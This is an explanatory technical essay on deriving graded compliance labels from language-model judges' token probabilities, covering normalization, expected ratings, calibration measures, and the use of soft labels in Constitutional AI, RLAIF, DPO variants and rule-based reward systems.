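# Graded labels from the token probabilities of language-model judges of rule compliance

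## How a judge model's output becomes a graded label

Developers of AI assistants write behavior rules, such as "refusals must not be judgmental", and then need to know which of many thousands of replies follow them. People read too slowly for that, so a second language model, called a judge, does much of the grading. The judge takes a reply and a behavior rule as input and outputs a verdict on whether the reply complies. Developers use these verdicts to filter or weight training data, or as a target for another model to learn.

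The simplest way to record a judge model's answer is as a hard label, either "complies" or "does not comply". To produce the answer, the model first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and software then picks a token. Anyone who can read those probabilities can compute a soft label from them, such as 0.84 where the hard label would be "complies".

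### Reading a yes or a no

Take one generated training example. A user has asked an assistant for help getting into a partner's email account. The reply declines, then adds that reading someone's messages is a betrayal of trust and that an honest conversation would do the couple more good. The judge's prompt contains the rule against judgmental refusals, the request, the reply, and an instruction to answer yes if the reply complies and no if it does not. The token that carries the answer is the verdict token, and the probabilities of all the candidates at that position form the output distribution. Suppose it looks like this:

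| Token at the verdict position | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.52 |
| "yes" | 0.20 |
| " Yes" (with a leading space) | 0.08 |
| "No" | 0.14 |
| "no" | 0.01 |
| everything else | 0.05 |

The three spellings of yes mean the same thing but are separate tokens in the vocabulary. The first step is therefore to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings, which gives 0.80 for yes and 0.15 for no. A script that counts only "Yes" and "No" gets 0.52 and 0.14, and its label of 0.79 is about 0.05 too low. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) added up "yes", "Yes" and "YES" in this way. They gave 15 language models 138 insurance cases, each with a written definition of what the policy covers and a short account of a loss, and asked whether the definition covered the loss. This task is similar to grading a reply against a written rule.

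Matching too loosely is also a mistake. In *Auditing the Judge*, a study of judges of mathematics answers, Gulati and Wunder (2026) counted 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open Google model, that a naive search for words beginning with "no" would match, including " not" and "November". Exact and loose matching gave almost identical results in their data because those stray tokens had almost no probability at the verdict position. This may not hold for other prompts and models, but it is easy to check.

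The second step divides by the total for the two answers:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842

This normalized probability is the usual yes/no soft label. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses the same formula for a judge whose prompt allows exactly one token, Yes or No.

Some systems keep the logit margin instead, the log-probability of yes minus that of no:

m = ln 0.80 − ln 0.15 = 1.67

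The name comes from the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each token before they become probabilities. To get a probability, the model exponentiates the token's logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, a formula that *JET* (2026) writes out in full. The divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, and for two single tokens the margin is simply the difference of their logits. (With several spellings per answer, add the probabilities first and take logarithms afterwards.)

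The margin m and the normalized probability p hold the same information, since p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and they rank replies in the same order. But the margin spreads out cases near 0 and 1 that the probability bunches together. For example, p rises only from 0.98 to 0.999 as the margin rises from 3.9 to 6.9. Across six combinations of model and dataset, Gulati and Wunder found that 68% to 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

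Normalizing also discards the leftover 0.05. That probability may belong to "The", as the start of a sentence like "The reply complies", in which case little is lost. It may instead belong to "Partially", an answer the prompt did not offer, in which case normalizing forces a doubtful case into a two-way split. A leftover of 0.05 does not move the label far in either case. But a judge with 0.08 on yes and 0.015 on no also gets a normalized score of 0.842, even though over nine tenths of its probability is on other tokens. This happens with weak models. In the insurance cases, the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters, without instruction tuning) never put more than 0.29 on the answer it favored, which leaves at least 0.42 for tokens outside yes and no. Storing the leftover next to the label requires one extra column and makes such cases easy to find.

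Purushothama and colleagues kept the leftover probability and tested four formulas on the same outputs: P(yes) alone, P(yes) − P(no), the normalized probability p, and the difference divided by the total. They measured how well each formula predicted the share of people who said the loss was covered. For GPT-4, all four had an R² of 0.60, meaning that each score accounted for 60% of the variation in the human shares. For the base Llama model with 70 billion parameters, R² ranged from 0.21 to 0.26. The last two formulas had to tie, because the divided difference equals 2p − 1. Still, the choice of formula mattered much less in their data than the wording of the question.

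Reading the verdict's probabilities requires knowing its position in the output. Purushothama and colleagues ended their prompts with the cue "Final answer is:" and checked the base 70-billion-parameter Llama's outputs by hand. Reading the first token agreed with reading the full text about 97% of the time and gave the wrong answer in 10 responses. *ReGround* (2026), where a model judges whether a passage helps to address a reviewer's comment, finds the last A or B in the generated text, strips whitespace, and reads the probabilities there. If neither letter appears, the script repeats the call a fixed number of times and then records a failure. A smaller problem is that some model interfaces return only the most likely tokens, so the losing answer can be missing from the list. In that case, *MoVa* (2025) sets the winning label to 1.0.

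Graded labels are harder to get from a judge that writes out its reasoning first. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict followed a reasoning field, and the chosen verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998 over 279 verdicts. The judge has already settled on a verdict in its reasoning by the time it writes the verdict token, so the soft label is nearly identical to a hard one. If an alternative is missing from the token probabilities, that is no evidence that the judge didn't consider it while reasoning.

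### Reading a rating

Many prompts ask for a rating instead, say from 1 (plainly breaks the rule) to 5 (fully complies). The same reply about the email account might get these probabilities:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The most likely rating is 4. The expected score weights each rating by its probability:

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.63

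Another reply might have probabilities of 0.01 on 2, 0.09 on 3, 0.50 on 4 and 0.40 on 5. Its most likely rating is also 4, but its expected score is 4.29. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this the information loss of discrete scoring and proves that two different distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores. The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common. Conversely, a judge certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 have different discrete scores but the same expected score of 3.

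Leftover probability distorts the score more here than in the yes/no case. If the five ratings together hold only 0.95, in the same proportions as above, the weighted sum without renormalization is 3.45 instead of 3.63, and the reply scores lower for reasons unrelated to the rule. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to G-Eval, an earlier method that averages ratings weighted by their probabilities. They normalize over the rating tokens before averaging.

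Is the expected score the right single number? That depends on the penalty for being wrong. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) sets out the standard result from decision theory. With access to the true probabilities, the mean minimizes expected squared error, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the most likely value gives the best chance of an exact match. For squared error the reason fits on one line. If Y is the true rating and v the number reported, then

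E[(Y − v)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − v)²

and only the last term depends on v. In the example the variance is 0.81, so reporting 3.63 costs 0.81 on average and reporting 4 costs 0.95. A gain, if not a dramatic one.

The result also depends on the judge's probabilities being the true ones. If a judge gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.45, but people would give a 4 to only one such reply in ten, the average of its ratings is optimal for the judge's probabilities but not necessarily for people's ratings. *TRACT* (2025), which applies the result to language-model judges, warns that averaging the ratings of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way (to predict the right token) can still leave a large squared error.

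A hard label can come from taking the most likely answer or from sampling an answer according to the probabilities. Taking the most likely answer gives "complies" whether its probability p is 0.51 or 0.99. Sampling gives "complies" in a fraction p of draws on average, but each draw adds noise with variance p(1 − p). For p = 0.842, the variance is 0.133, which is a standard deviation of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging repeated samples reduces the noise slowly. It takes 54 draws to bring the standard deviation down to 0.05, whereas reading the probability once gives p with no sampling noise.

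*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the same reduction in variance for benchmark questions. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, sampling noise contributes 1/6 to the variance of a sampled answer's score and real differences between questions contribute 1/12, so using the probabilities instead removes two thirds of the total. The paper advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get the same effect, because that changes the model's behavior and may add bias while reducing noise.

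### Calibration and ranking

A reader may take a label of 0.84 to mean that 84% of replies with that label comply. A judge is calibrated if its labels match compliance rates in this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of cases and is separate from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which of its answers are wrong.

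Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Sort the cases into bins by label, take the difference in each bin between the average label and the fraction that in fact complied, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |fraction compliant − average label|

Some papers bin the probability of "complies". Others bin the probability of whichever answer the model favored, so a label of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "does not comply". The number of bins also matters, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that authors seldom justify their choice.

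The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the label and y is 1 if the reply complies and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is lowest when the labels equal the true frequencies. Unlike ECE, it does not reward a judge for giving every case the overall compliance rate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen compliant reply has a higher label than a randomly chosen non-compliant one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the labels. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

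An invented example shows how these measures differ. Suppose five of ten replies comply. Judge A gives each compliant reply 0.97 and each non-compliant reply 0.92, while Judge B gives all ten 0.50.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0.445 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.424 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Judge A has sorted the replies without a single error, and its numbers are nonsense as probabilities. Judge B is perfectly calibrated and has sorted nothing. (With bins fine enough to put 0.92 and 0.97 apart, Judge A's ECE rises to 0.475 on the same data.)

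Which of the two judges a developer should prefer depends on how the labels will be used. Labels need to be calibrated if the developer relies on their actual values, for example by keeping every reply labelled above 0.9. With Judge A, that cutoff keeps all ten replies, though half of them break the rule. Using Judge A's labels as training targets has the same weakness, because the model learns to give 0.92 to replies that break the rule and no later step corrects this. Weighting examples by their labels is hardly better, since each bad reply then counts 95% as much as a good one.

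Selecting the best tenth or the best half of the cases requires only their ranking, and Judge A ranks them perfectly. Gulati and Wunder point out that for any selection of fixed size, every strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same cases.

A developer with some labelled replies could look at Judge A's scores, set the cut-off at 0.95 and lose nothing. But that cut-off is only known to work on the data used to choose it. Gulati and Wunder first set their thresholds on training data, but stopped because a threshold tuned to a given precision no longer achieves it when the share of errors or the scores shift between training and test data.

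For someone keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of examples, the error rate within that tenth is a more suitable measure than AUROC, which averages over slices of every size. Gulati and Wunder compared the judge's yes-probability with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On grade-school mathematics problems with the model Qwen2.5, the judge's AUROC was 0.873 and the probe's was 0.858, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when each method could flag only 5% of answers for review, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the judge caught 31%.

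The same experiments measured how much accuracy is lost when the judge's probability is hardened into a plain YES or NO. On those problems, the Qwen2.5 judge's AUROC was 0.873 with the probability and 0.582 with the verdict alone. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the loss ranged from 0.145 to 0.29. A two-valued label leaves most answers tied, and here the ties hid most of the judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. These were mathematics answers, whose correctness is not in dispute, whereas compliance with behavior rules is less clear-cut.

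### What a label of 0.6 can express

Suppose the judge gives the refusal about the email account a label of 0.6. At least three different situations could lie behind it.

The judge may be uncertain about a question that has an answer. For example, the developer may have a written guideline that counts any remark about the user's motives as judgmental, but the prompt doesn't include it. More context or a better model would move the label toward 0 or 1.

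People may disagree about how the rule applies. Some readers take the reply's closing advice as kindness and others as a sermon, and more information about the reply won't settle the disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) represents such disagreement as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator labels an item positive, which is a different target from the majority label.

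A label of 0.6 may also mean that the reply complies in part. For example, its opening may be a neutral refusal while its ending is not. Everyone can be certain of this and agree that 0.6 is a fair description of how far the reply complies.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also distinguish uncertainty due to the model's ignorance from uncertainty due to an ambiguous input, and note that the standard calibration measures treat the two alike. Behavior rules raise a more basic problem, because calibration needs an outcome to compare the label with. If six in ten people think that a reply complies, a label of 0.6 is right as a forecast of one person's vote but far too low as a forecast of the majority verdict, since the majority is known to think the reply complies. A partly compliant reply has no yes-or-no outcome until somebody decides how much compliance is enough.

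Disagreement on this scale is common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language-model judge giving yes/no verdicts matched the most common label 80% of the time when three or four of the five had agreed, and 75.5% of the time when only two had.

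On average, a model's probabilities somewhat follow the split among people. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models to write out a probability for each category a text could belong to (written numbers, not token probabilities) and compared these with human votes. On news sentences with five annotators each, the soft labels were about half as far from the vote shares as the hard labels made from the same answers. That comparison favors soft labels a little, because a label that puts everything on one category must miss whenever the votes split. Better evidence comes from comparing sentences with the same predicted category. Among sentences that a model had called factual, a higher stated probability generally went with more human votes for "factual", and the same was true of opinion. They found no comparable trend for the category "mixed", which is discouraging for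 anyone hoping to infer partial compliance from a probability.

The link is weaker when the distributions come from the judge itself. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of the judge's distribution with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 replies. It found a weak correlation for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and none for complexity or verbosity.

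A graded label can be badly wrong in a single case. One of the insurance policies covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. In the case, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, while 17% of the people who read the case thought the policy covered it. Someone who saw only the label could assume near-consensus that the damage was covered, when people nearly agreed that it was not.

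The wording of the question also affects the verdict, so a label of 0.6 may reflect the prompt as much as the reply. The same study put every case to every model in nine phrasings, some with the answers in reverse order, some with a negation, and some asking for agreement with a statement. Only 9 of 2,070 pairs of model and case got the same verdict under all nine. Several of the phrasings, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered", are awkward for people too, but even without the four most disruptive ones, the verdicts were unanimous in only about a third of the pairs.

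A rating scale can help a little with partial compliance if the label keeps the whole distribution, not just the expected score. On a scale from 1 to 5, an expected score of 3 can come from nearly all the probability being on 3, which suggests that the judge rates the reply as half-compliant. It can also come from an even split between 1 and 5, which suggests either that the judge is uncertain whether the reply complies or breaks the rule, or that the split reflects real disagreement among readers.

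## Constitutional AI: option probabilities as harmlessness labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful replies. A language model did that labelling instead, guided by a short list of written principles (the "constitution"), and its token probabilities were used as soft labels for training. People still labelled replies for helpfulness.

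The judge in this system compares two replies instead of grading one. Its label is the probability that reply A follows a principle better than reply B, so the label can be near 0.5 whether both replies follow the principle or both break it.

### From two replies to a training target

Before the labelling, the team fine-tuned an assistant on corrected versions of its own answers. To produce these, a model criticized a harmful reply in light of a principle and then rewrote it.

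1. The assistant receives a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior and generates two replies.
2. A script draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, receives a few worked examples, then the conversation, the principle, the two replies as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:".
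4. The script reads the log-probabilities of (A) and (B) and normalizes the two probabilities.
5. The normalized probabilities become the target for a preference model, a network that learns to give any single reply a score.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its replies get higher scores.

The feedback model was a pretrained language model that had only learned to predict text. It labelled one pair of responses for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The team trained one preference model on the feedback model's comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

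In the earlier example, a user asks for help getting into a partner's email account. Suppose reply A declines plainly, reply B declines and lectures the user, and the judge assigns probabilities of 0.63 to (A) and 0.27 to (B). Normalizing these probabilities gives a target of 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70 in favor of A.

### Soft targets, sampled labels and the likelier answer

Let Δ be the preference model's score for A minus its score for B. The preference model converts this gap into a probability that A is better, σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). With a soft target p, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

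L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, or Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the logit margin from the yes/no case, with (A) and (B) in place of yes and no, and it equals 0.85 in the email example. The preference model therefore learns to express the judge's log-odds as a difference between two scores.

Now suppose the developer samples one answer from the judge at temperature 1 and keeps only that. The hard label y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (ignoring draws that are neither answer). Because the loss is linear in the target, replacing p with y and averaging over draws gives

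E[−y ln σ(Δ) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(Δ))] = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ))

which is the soft loss exactly. The only difference is noise. When the gap is already at its best value of 0.85, the soft label gives a slope of zero, while the sampled label gives −0.30 in seven cases out of ten and +0.70 in the other three. Over 182,831 comparisons most of this cancels out.

The equivalence has limits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so (A) comes up 84% of the time instead of 70%. If the developer draws each label once and trains on the data for several rounds, a large preference model can also memorize the labels that happened to favor the less likely option.

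Always taking the likelier answer is a different matter, because the target becomes 1 whenever A is ahead. The loss is then −ln σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap. Imagine 1,000 pairs that look alike to the preference model, all with p = 0.70. Soft labels lead to a gap of 0.85. Sampled labels favor A about 700 times and B about 300 times, and lead to nearly the same gap. With the likelier answer, all 1,000 labels favor A, and the gap widens until training stops or some other constraint holds it back. (Real pairs that look alike will have differing values of p, some below 0.5, so a little gradation survives.)

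The same linearity explains the effect of drawing principles at random. The preference model isn't given the principle the judge applied to a pair, so its expected loss is the same as if the label were the average of the judge's probabilities over all 16 principles. If A gets 0.9 under a principle about danger and 0.3 under one against preachy replies, the two average to 0.6. Bai and colleagues found that this mixing made the preference model's behavior notably more robust than using a single principle for every label. Mixing would be less suitable for a developer who needs to know whether a reply breaks one particular rule, since the score combines all the principles.

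### The evidence that soft labels were better

Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones without chain of thought. The claim appears in a list of strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to lead to more diverse and better responses, and the paper gives no table or effect size for it.

"Constitutional AI" describes the hard labels only as 0's and 1's, which could mean either sampled answers or the more likely answer. The gain from soft labels came from lower noise if the hard labels were sampled, and probably from a different training target if they were the more likely answer. The paper suggests that soft labels did better because they were fairly well calibrated, citing earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues on multiple-choice questions. That explanation only works if the hard labels were the more likely answer, because sampled labels would favor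 each option at the rate given by the soft labels.

The paper plots the calibration of its 52-billion-parameter model's labels on comparisons the team had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the labels were reasonably well calibrated. This is encouraging, but the set is small. It has 438 comparisons, so even if all of them were plotted in ten equal bins, each bin would hold about 44, and the observed accuracy in a bin near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A more serious problem is that the team wrote each of these pairs to have a better and a worse reply, whereas each training pair was two samples from the same assistant, so the calibration may not carry over to the training pairs.

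Crowdworkers judged assistants trained with the full pipeline less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. This result supports using AI labels in general but provides little evidence on whether they need to be soft.

### Chain of thought and clamping

The team also prompted the judge to reason step by step before answering. For this they replaced the pretrained model with one trained with human feedback to be helpful, which wrote better reasoning. On the 438 written comparisons, reasoning made larger models considerably more accurate.

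But the reasoning usually included an explicit choice of one option, which again pushed the labels close to 0 or 1. The team therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for the main results. Assistants trained without clamping gave more extreme responses. The paper has no table for these findings either.

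The gap formula gives an idea of how drastic this is:

| Target | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 |

Clamping a label of 0.99 to 0.60 shrinks the intended gap by a factor of eleven but restores none of the gradation that the reasoning removed. If nearly every raw label is close to 0 or 1, then nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and a pair where one reply is plainly dangerous gets the same label as a near tie. Averaging over many similar pairs can still recover some gradation. If the judge favors A in 70% of them, the clamped labels average 0.54 and the gap is 0.16, compared with 0.41 when it favors A every time.

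The clamp would correct the calibration if the judge, after reasoning, picked the better reply about 60% of the time. On an older and easier set of 221 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' models were right well over 90% of the time, though the training pairs were presumably harder. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 labeled Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons and, with chain of thought, agreed with the human choice 70.6% of the time. A target of 0.7 would imply a gap of 0.85, twice what the clamp allows. This figure comes from a different judge and different pairs, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 0.6 was too low to be a calibrated probability.

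The clamp seems more likely to work as regularization, a deliberate limit on how strongly a model fits its labels. The algebra is consistent with this. The loss for a target of 0.6 equals 0.2 times the loss for a hard label plus 0.8 times the loss for a target of 0.5, and the second term pulls the two scores together whatever the replies contain.

Smaller gaps could have made the assistant less extreme in at least two ways. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and shrinking all the rewards then has the same effect as raising that penalty. The preference model also learned from human helpfulness labels, which weren't clamped, so clamping may have given helpfulness more weight relative to harmlessness. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations.

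An alternative is to sample several chains of reasoning and average the probabilities. If 70% of the chains end in (A), one chain gives a label near 0 or 1, but the average over many chains approaches 0.70. Bai and colleagues tried this with five chains on their written comparisons and got a small further gain in accuracy. A label averaged over five chains is still coarse, with a standard error of 0.20 when the true share is 0.70.

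Averaging over many chains only removes noise, since training on one random chain per pair has the same expected loss, by the argument about sampled labels. If nearly every chain for a pair picks the same reply, the average stays near 0 or 1 and the preference model still learns a large gap between the two replies' scores.

Lee and colleagues got worse results with averaging when they labeled summaries of Reddit posts. A single chain at temperature 0 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time. Averaging 16 chains gave 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0, and using 4 chains instead of 16 made almost no difference. They suspect that higher temperatures produce worse reasoning. They measured only whether the label favored the same summary as people did, so the averaged labels could still have been better calibrated than the single-chain ones.

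### RLAIF: averaging over both orders

Lee and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They give the judge a text and two candidate replies in a prompt that ends with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". They apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", the same normalization as for (A) and (B). They then train the preference model, which they call the reward model, on the resulting probabilities with the cross-entropy loss above.

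They query the judge twice per pair, with the replies in opposite orders, and average the two distributions, because judges often favor a reply because of its position. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second.

Soft labels make it easy to reduce position bias by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the replies. If a judge gives 0.95 to whichever reply comes first, each reply averages 0.5, and the pair trains the reward model to score them equally. A hard label would need an arbitrary tie-break. Averaging probabilities doesn't correct the bias perfectly, though. Suppose the judge's log-odds for a reply would be 0.5 without the bias, and the reply's position adds or subtracts 2. The two probabilities are then 0.92 and 0.18, which average to 0.55, while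 an unbiased judge would give 0.62. Averaging the log-odds and then converting the result to a probability would recover 0.62, provided the bias is a constant shift in log-odds.

Human evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF assistant's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the assistant trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting model. AI and human labels did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they convey more information than a one-hot label, which puts all the weight on one answer, but these experiments don't compare the two kinds of label.

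One of their side experiments bears on the trade-off between reasoning and gradation. They labelled summaries once with a short prompt and no reasoning, and once with a detailed prompt and reasoning. The labels with reasoning agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on the labels without reasoning predicted held-out human preferences better (77.9% against 74.2%), as one might expect if reasoning had removed useful gradation. After reinforcement learning, however, people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the reasoning labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The cause is unclear because the prompts also differed in detail.

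The team also tried training without a reward model. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the expected score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, serves as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from an otherwise similar version with a reward model 60% of the time (56% after the length correction). The gain may not come from the graded score, because this version also avoids distilling the judge's labels into another model and uses a judge that doesn't go out of date as the assistant changes.

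A judge's mistakes carry over into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a reply with the probability that an AI does, and raises the question of how the AI's bias affects what the model learns. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was less accurate on summary pairs about which human annotators were unsure. Hard labels give all pairs equal weight, but soft labels give these pairs less if the judge's probabilities for them are close to 50%.

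Lin and colleagues also re-ran both labelling methods on three newer base models, and labels in the style of Lee and colleagues did better each time. For example, Llama 3 8B trained with these labels beat its base model in 88% of harmlessness comparisons, against 83% with Constitutional AI labels, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The two methods differ in their prompts, use of reasoning and handling of order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels either.

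### Target or weight in direct preference optimization

A controlled comparison of soft and hard labels comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of replies without a separate preference model. DPO treats the assistant itself as the source of the scores. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since training began, where β is a constant the developer sets. Let h be the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other, and p the soft label for the preferred reply, between 0.5 and 1. The paper compares three losses:

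- ordinary DPO, with hard labels: −ln σ(h)
- conservative DPO, with p as a target: −p ln σ(h) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(h))
- geometric DPO, with p as a weight: −ln σ((2p − 1)h)

Conservative DPO has the same loss as the soft-target preference model, with h in place of Δ. Geometric DPO replaces each reply's probability with a weighted geometric average of both replies' probabilities. This simplifies to the factor 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.1 for 0.55, and zero for a tie.

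At the start of training, when h is 0, conservative and geometric DPO with the same β both push h up with a strength of p − 0.5. With a label of 0.6, conservative DPO stops pushing when h reaches 0.41. At h = 1.5, it pushes h back down with a strength of 0.22, while geometric DPO still pushes h up with a strength of 0.09. Conservative DPO needs calibrated labels because it treats the label as a probability to match, whereas geometric DPO uses it as a measure of how much the pair should count.

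An instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model labeled the pairs of replies. Each label was computed from the model's log-probabilities for "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of the replies. On the standard datasets, most labels were between 0.95 and 1, so soft labels would have differed little from hard ones. The experimenters therefore built new pairs in which the two replies were closer in quality. They made the hard labels by taking the more likely answer from the same probabilities, so only the treatment of the label differed. The table shows how often the trained model's replies beat reference replies from PaLM 2.

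| Dataset | Before training | DPO (hard) | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, labels of 0.8 and above removed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft labels used as weights beat hard labels by two to three points throughout. Soft labels used as targets mostly did worse than hard labels, by 16 points on the plans without confident labels. However, with a related method that uses a squared loss, soft targets beat hard labels on harmless dialogue, 81.9% to 80.4%, and the geometric version reached 87.2%.

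The same PaLM 2 judge that labelled the training pairs also decided these wins, so part of the gain could come from a closer fit to that judge's preferences, and human evaluators might have seen a smaller difference. Geometric DPO also performed best with a larger β (0.3 on the plans, against 0.1 for ordinary DPO), because the factor 2p − 1 scales down every update.

Soft targets did badly here, although Anthropic found them much better than hard labels. The paper's explanation is a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing replies. Conservative DPO was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO predicted 94% of the judge's choices on pairs like its training data but only 62% on pairs with plans from GPT-4. Even a model that reproduces preferences faithfully can write mediocre replies, because generation at temperature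 0 follows the model's most probable continuation, which may not have the highest reward.

In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data clustered around two of them, one with a low reward. Conservative DPO matched the data closely, and its most probable action was in the low-reward cluster. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved toward the high-reward actions.

Constitutional AI used the soft targets to train a separate preference model, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that this model scored highly. The two results are therefore compatible. Developers have good reason to use soft labels as targets when training a scorer, but may do better to use them as weights when training the assistant directly.

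### When the graded label measures the wrong thing

Hard labels have also outperformed soft labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The labels came from continuing the solution eight times from a given step, not from a judge's token probabilities, and the soft label was the estimated chance of success from that step. Soft and hard labels did about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out noisy examples.

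The proposed explanation is that many correct steps had soft labels below 1 because a later step could still go wrong. The label measured future success, but the model was meant to learn whether the step was correct. An estimate from eight runs is also noisy. A compliance label for a clear-cut rule could fail in the same way if the judge gives a plainly compliant reply 0.7 because the prompt is odd or the topic is unfamiliar.

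Token probabilities can also serve directly as rewards, rather than as training targets. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a verifier model checks an answer for correctness and outputs 1 or 0. The binary reward is 1 if the sampled verdict is 1. Its expected value is the probability of a 1, so the argument about sampled labels also applies to any reinforcement learning method whose updates are linear in the reward. The soft reward is P(1) when the sampled verdict is 1, and 1 − P(0) when it is 0. If other tokens hold some probability, an unfavorable verdict therefore gives a higher reward than a favorable one. With 0.80 on 1 and 0.15 on 0, the reward is 0.80 for a favorable verdict and 0.85 for an unfavorable one. Normalizing over the two tokens first gives 0.84 in both cases.

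*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives another reason for graded rewards in instruction following, which is that a single binary reward is too coarse when a reply satisfies some requirements and misses others. Asking the judge about each requirement separately can show which ones the reply missed, unlike a single probability of 0.6 for the whole reply.

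## Two reward systems that ask yes or no for each written rule

A single compliance score for a whole reply doesn't show which requirement the reply missed. One remedy is to ask the judge about each requirement separately. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built a reward for safety training this way. The judge answers yes or no to a list of narrow statements about a reply. Reinforcement learning directly uses a weighted sum of the probabilities of those answers, whereas Constitutional AI first trained a preference model on its soft labels.

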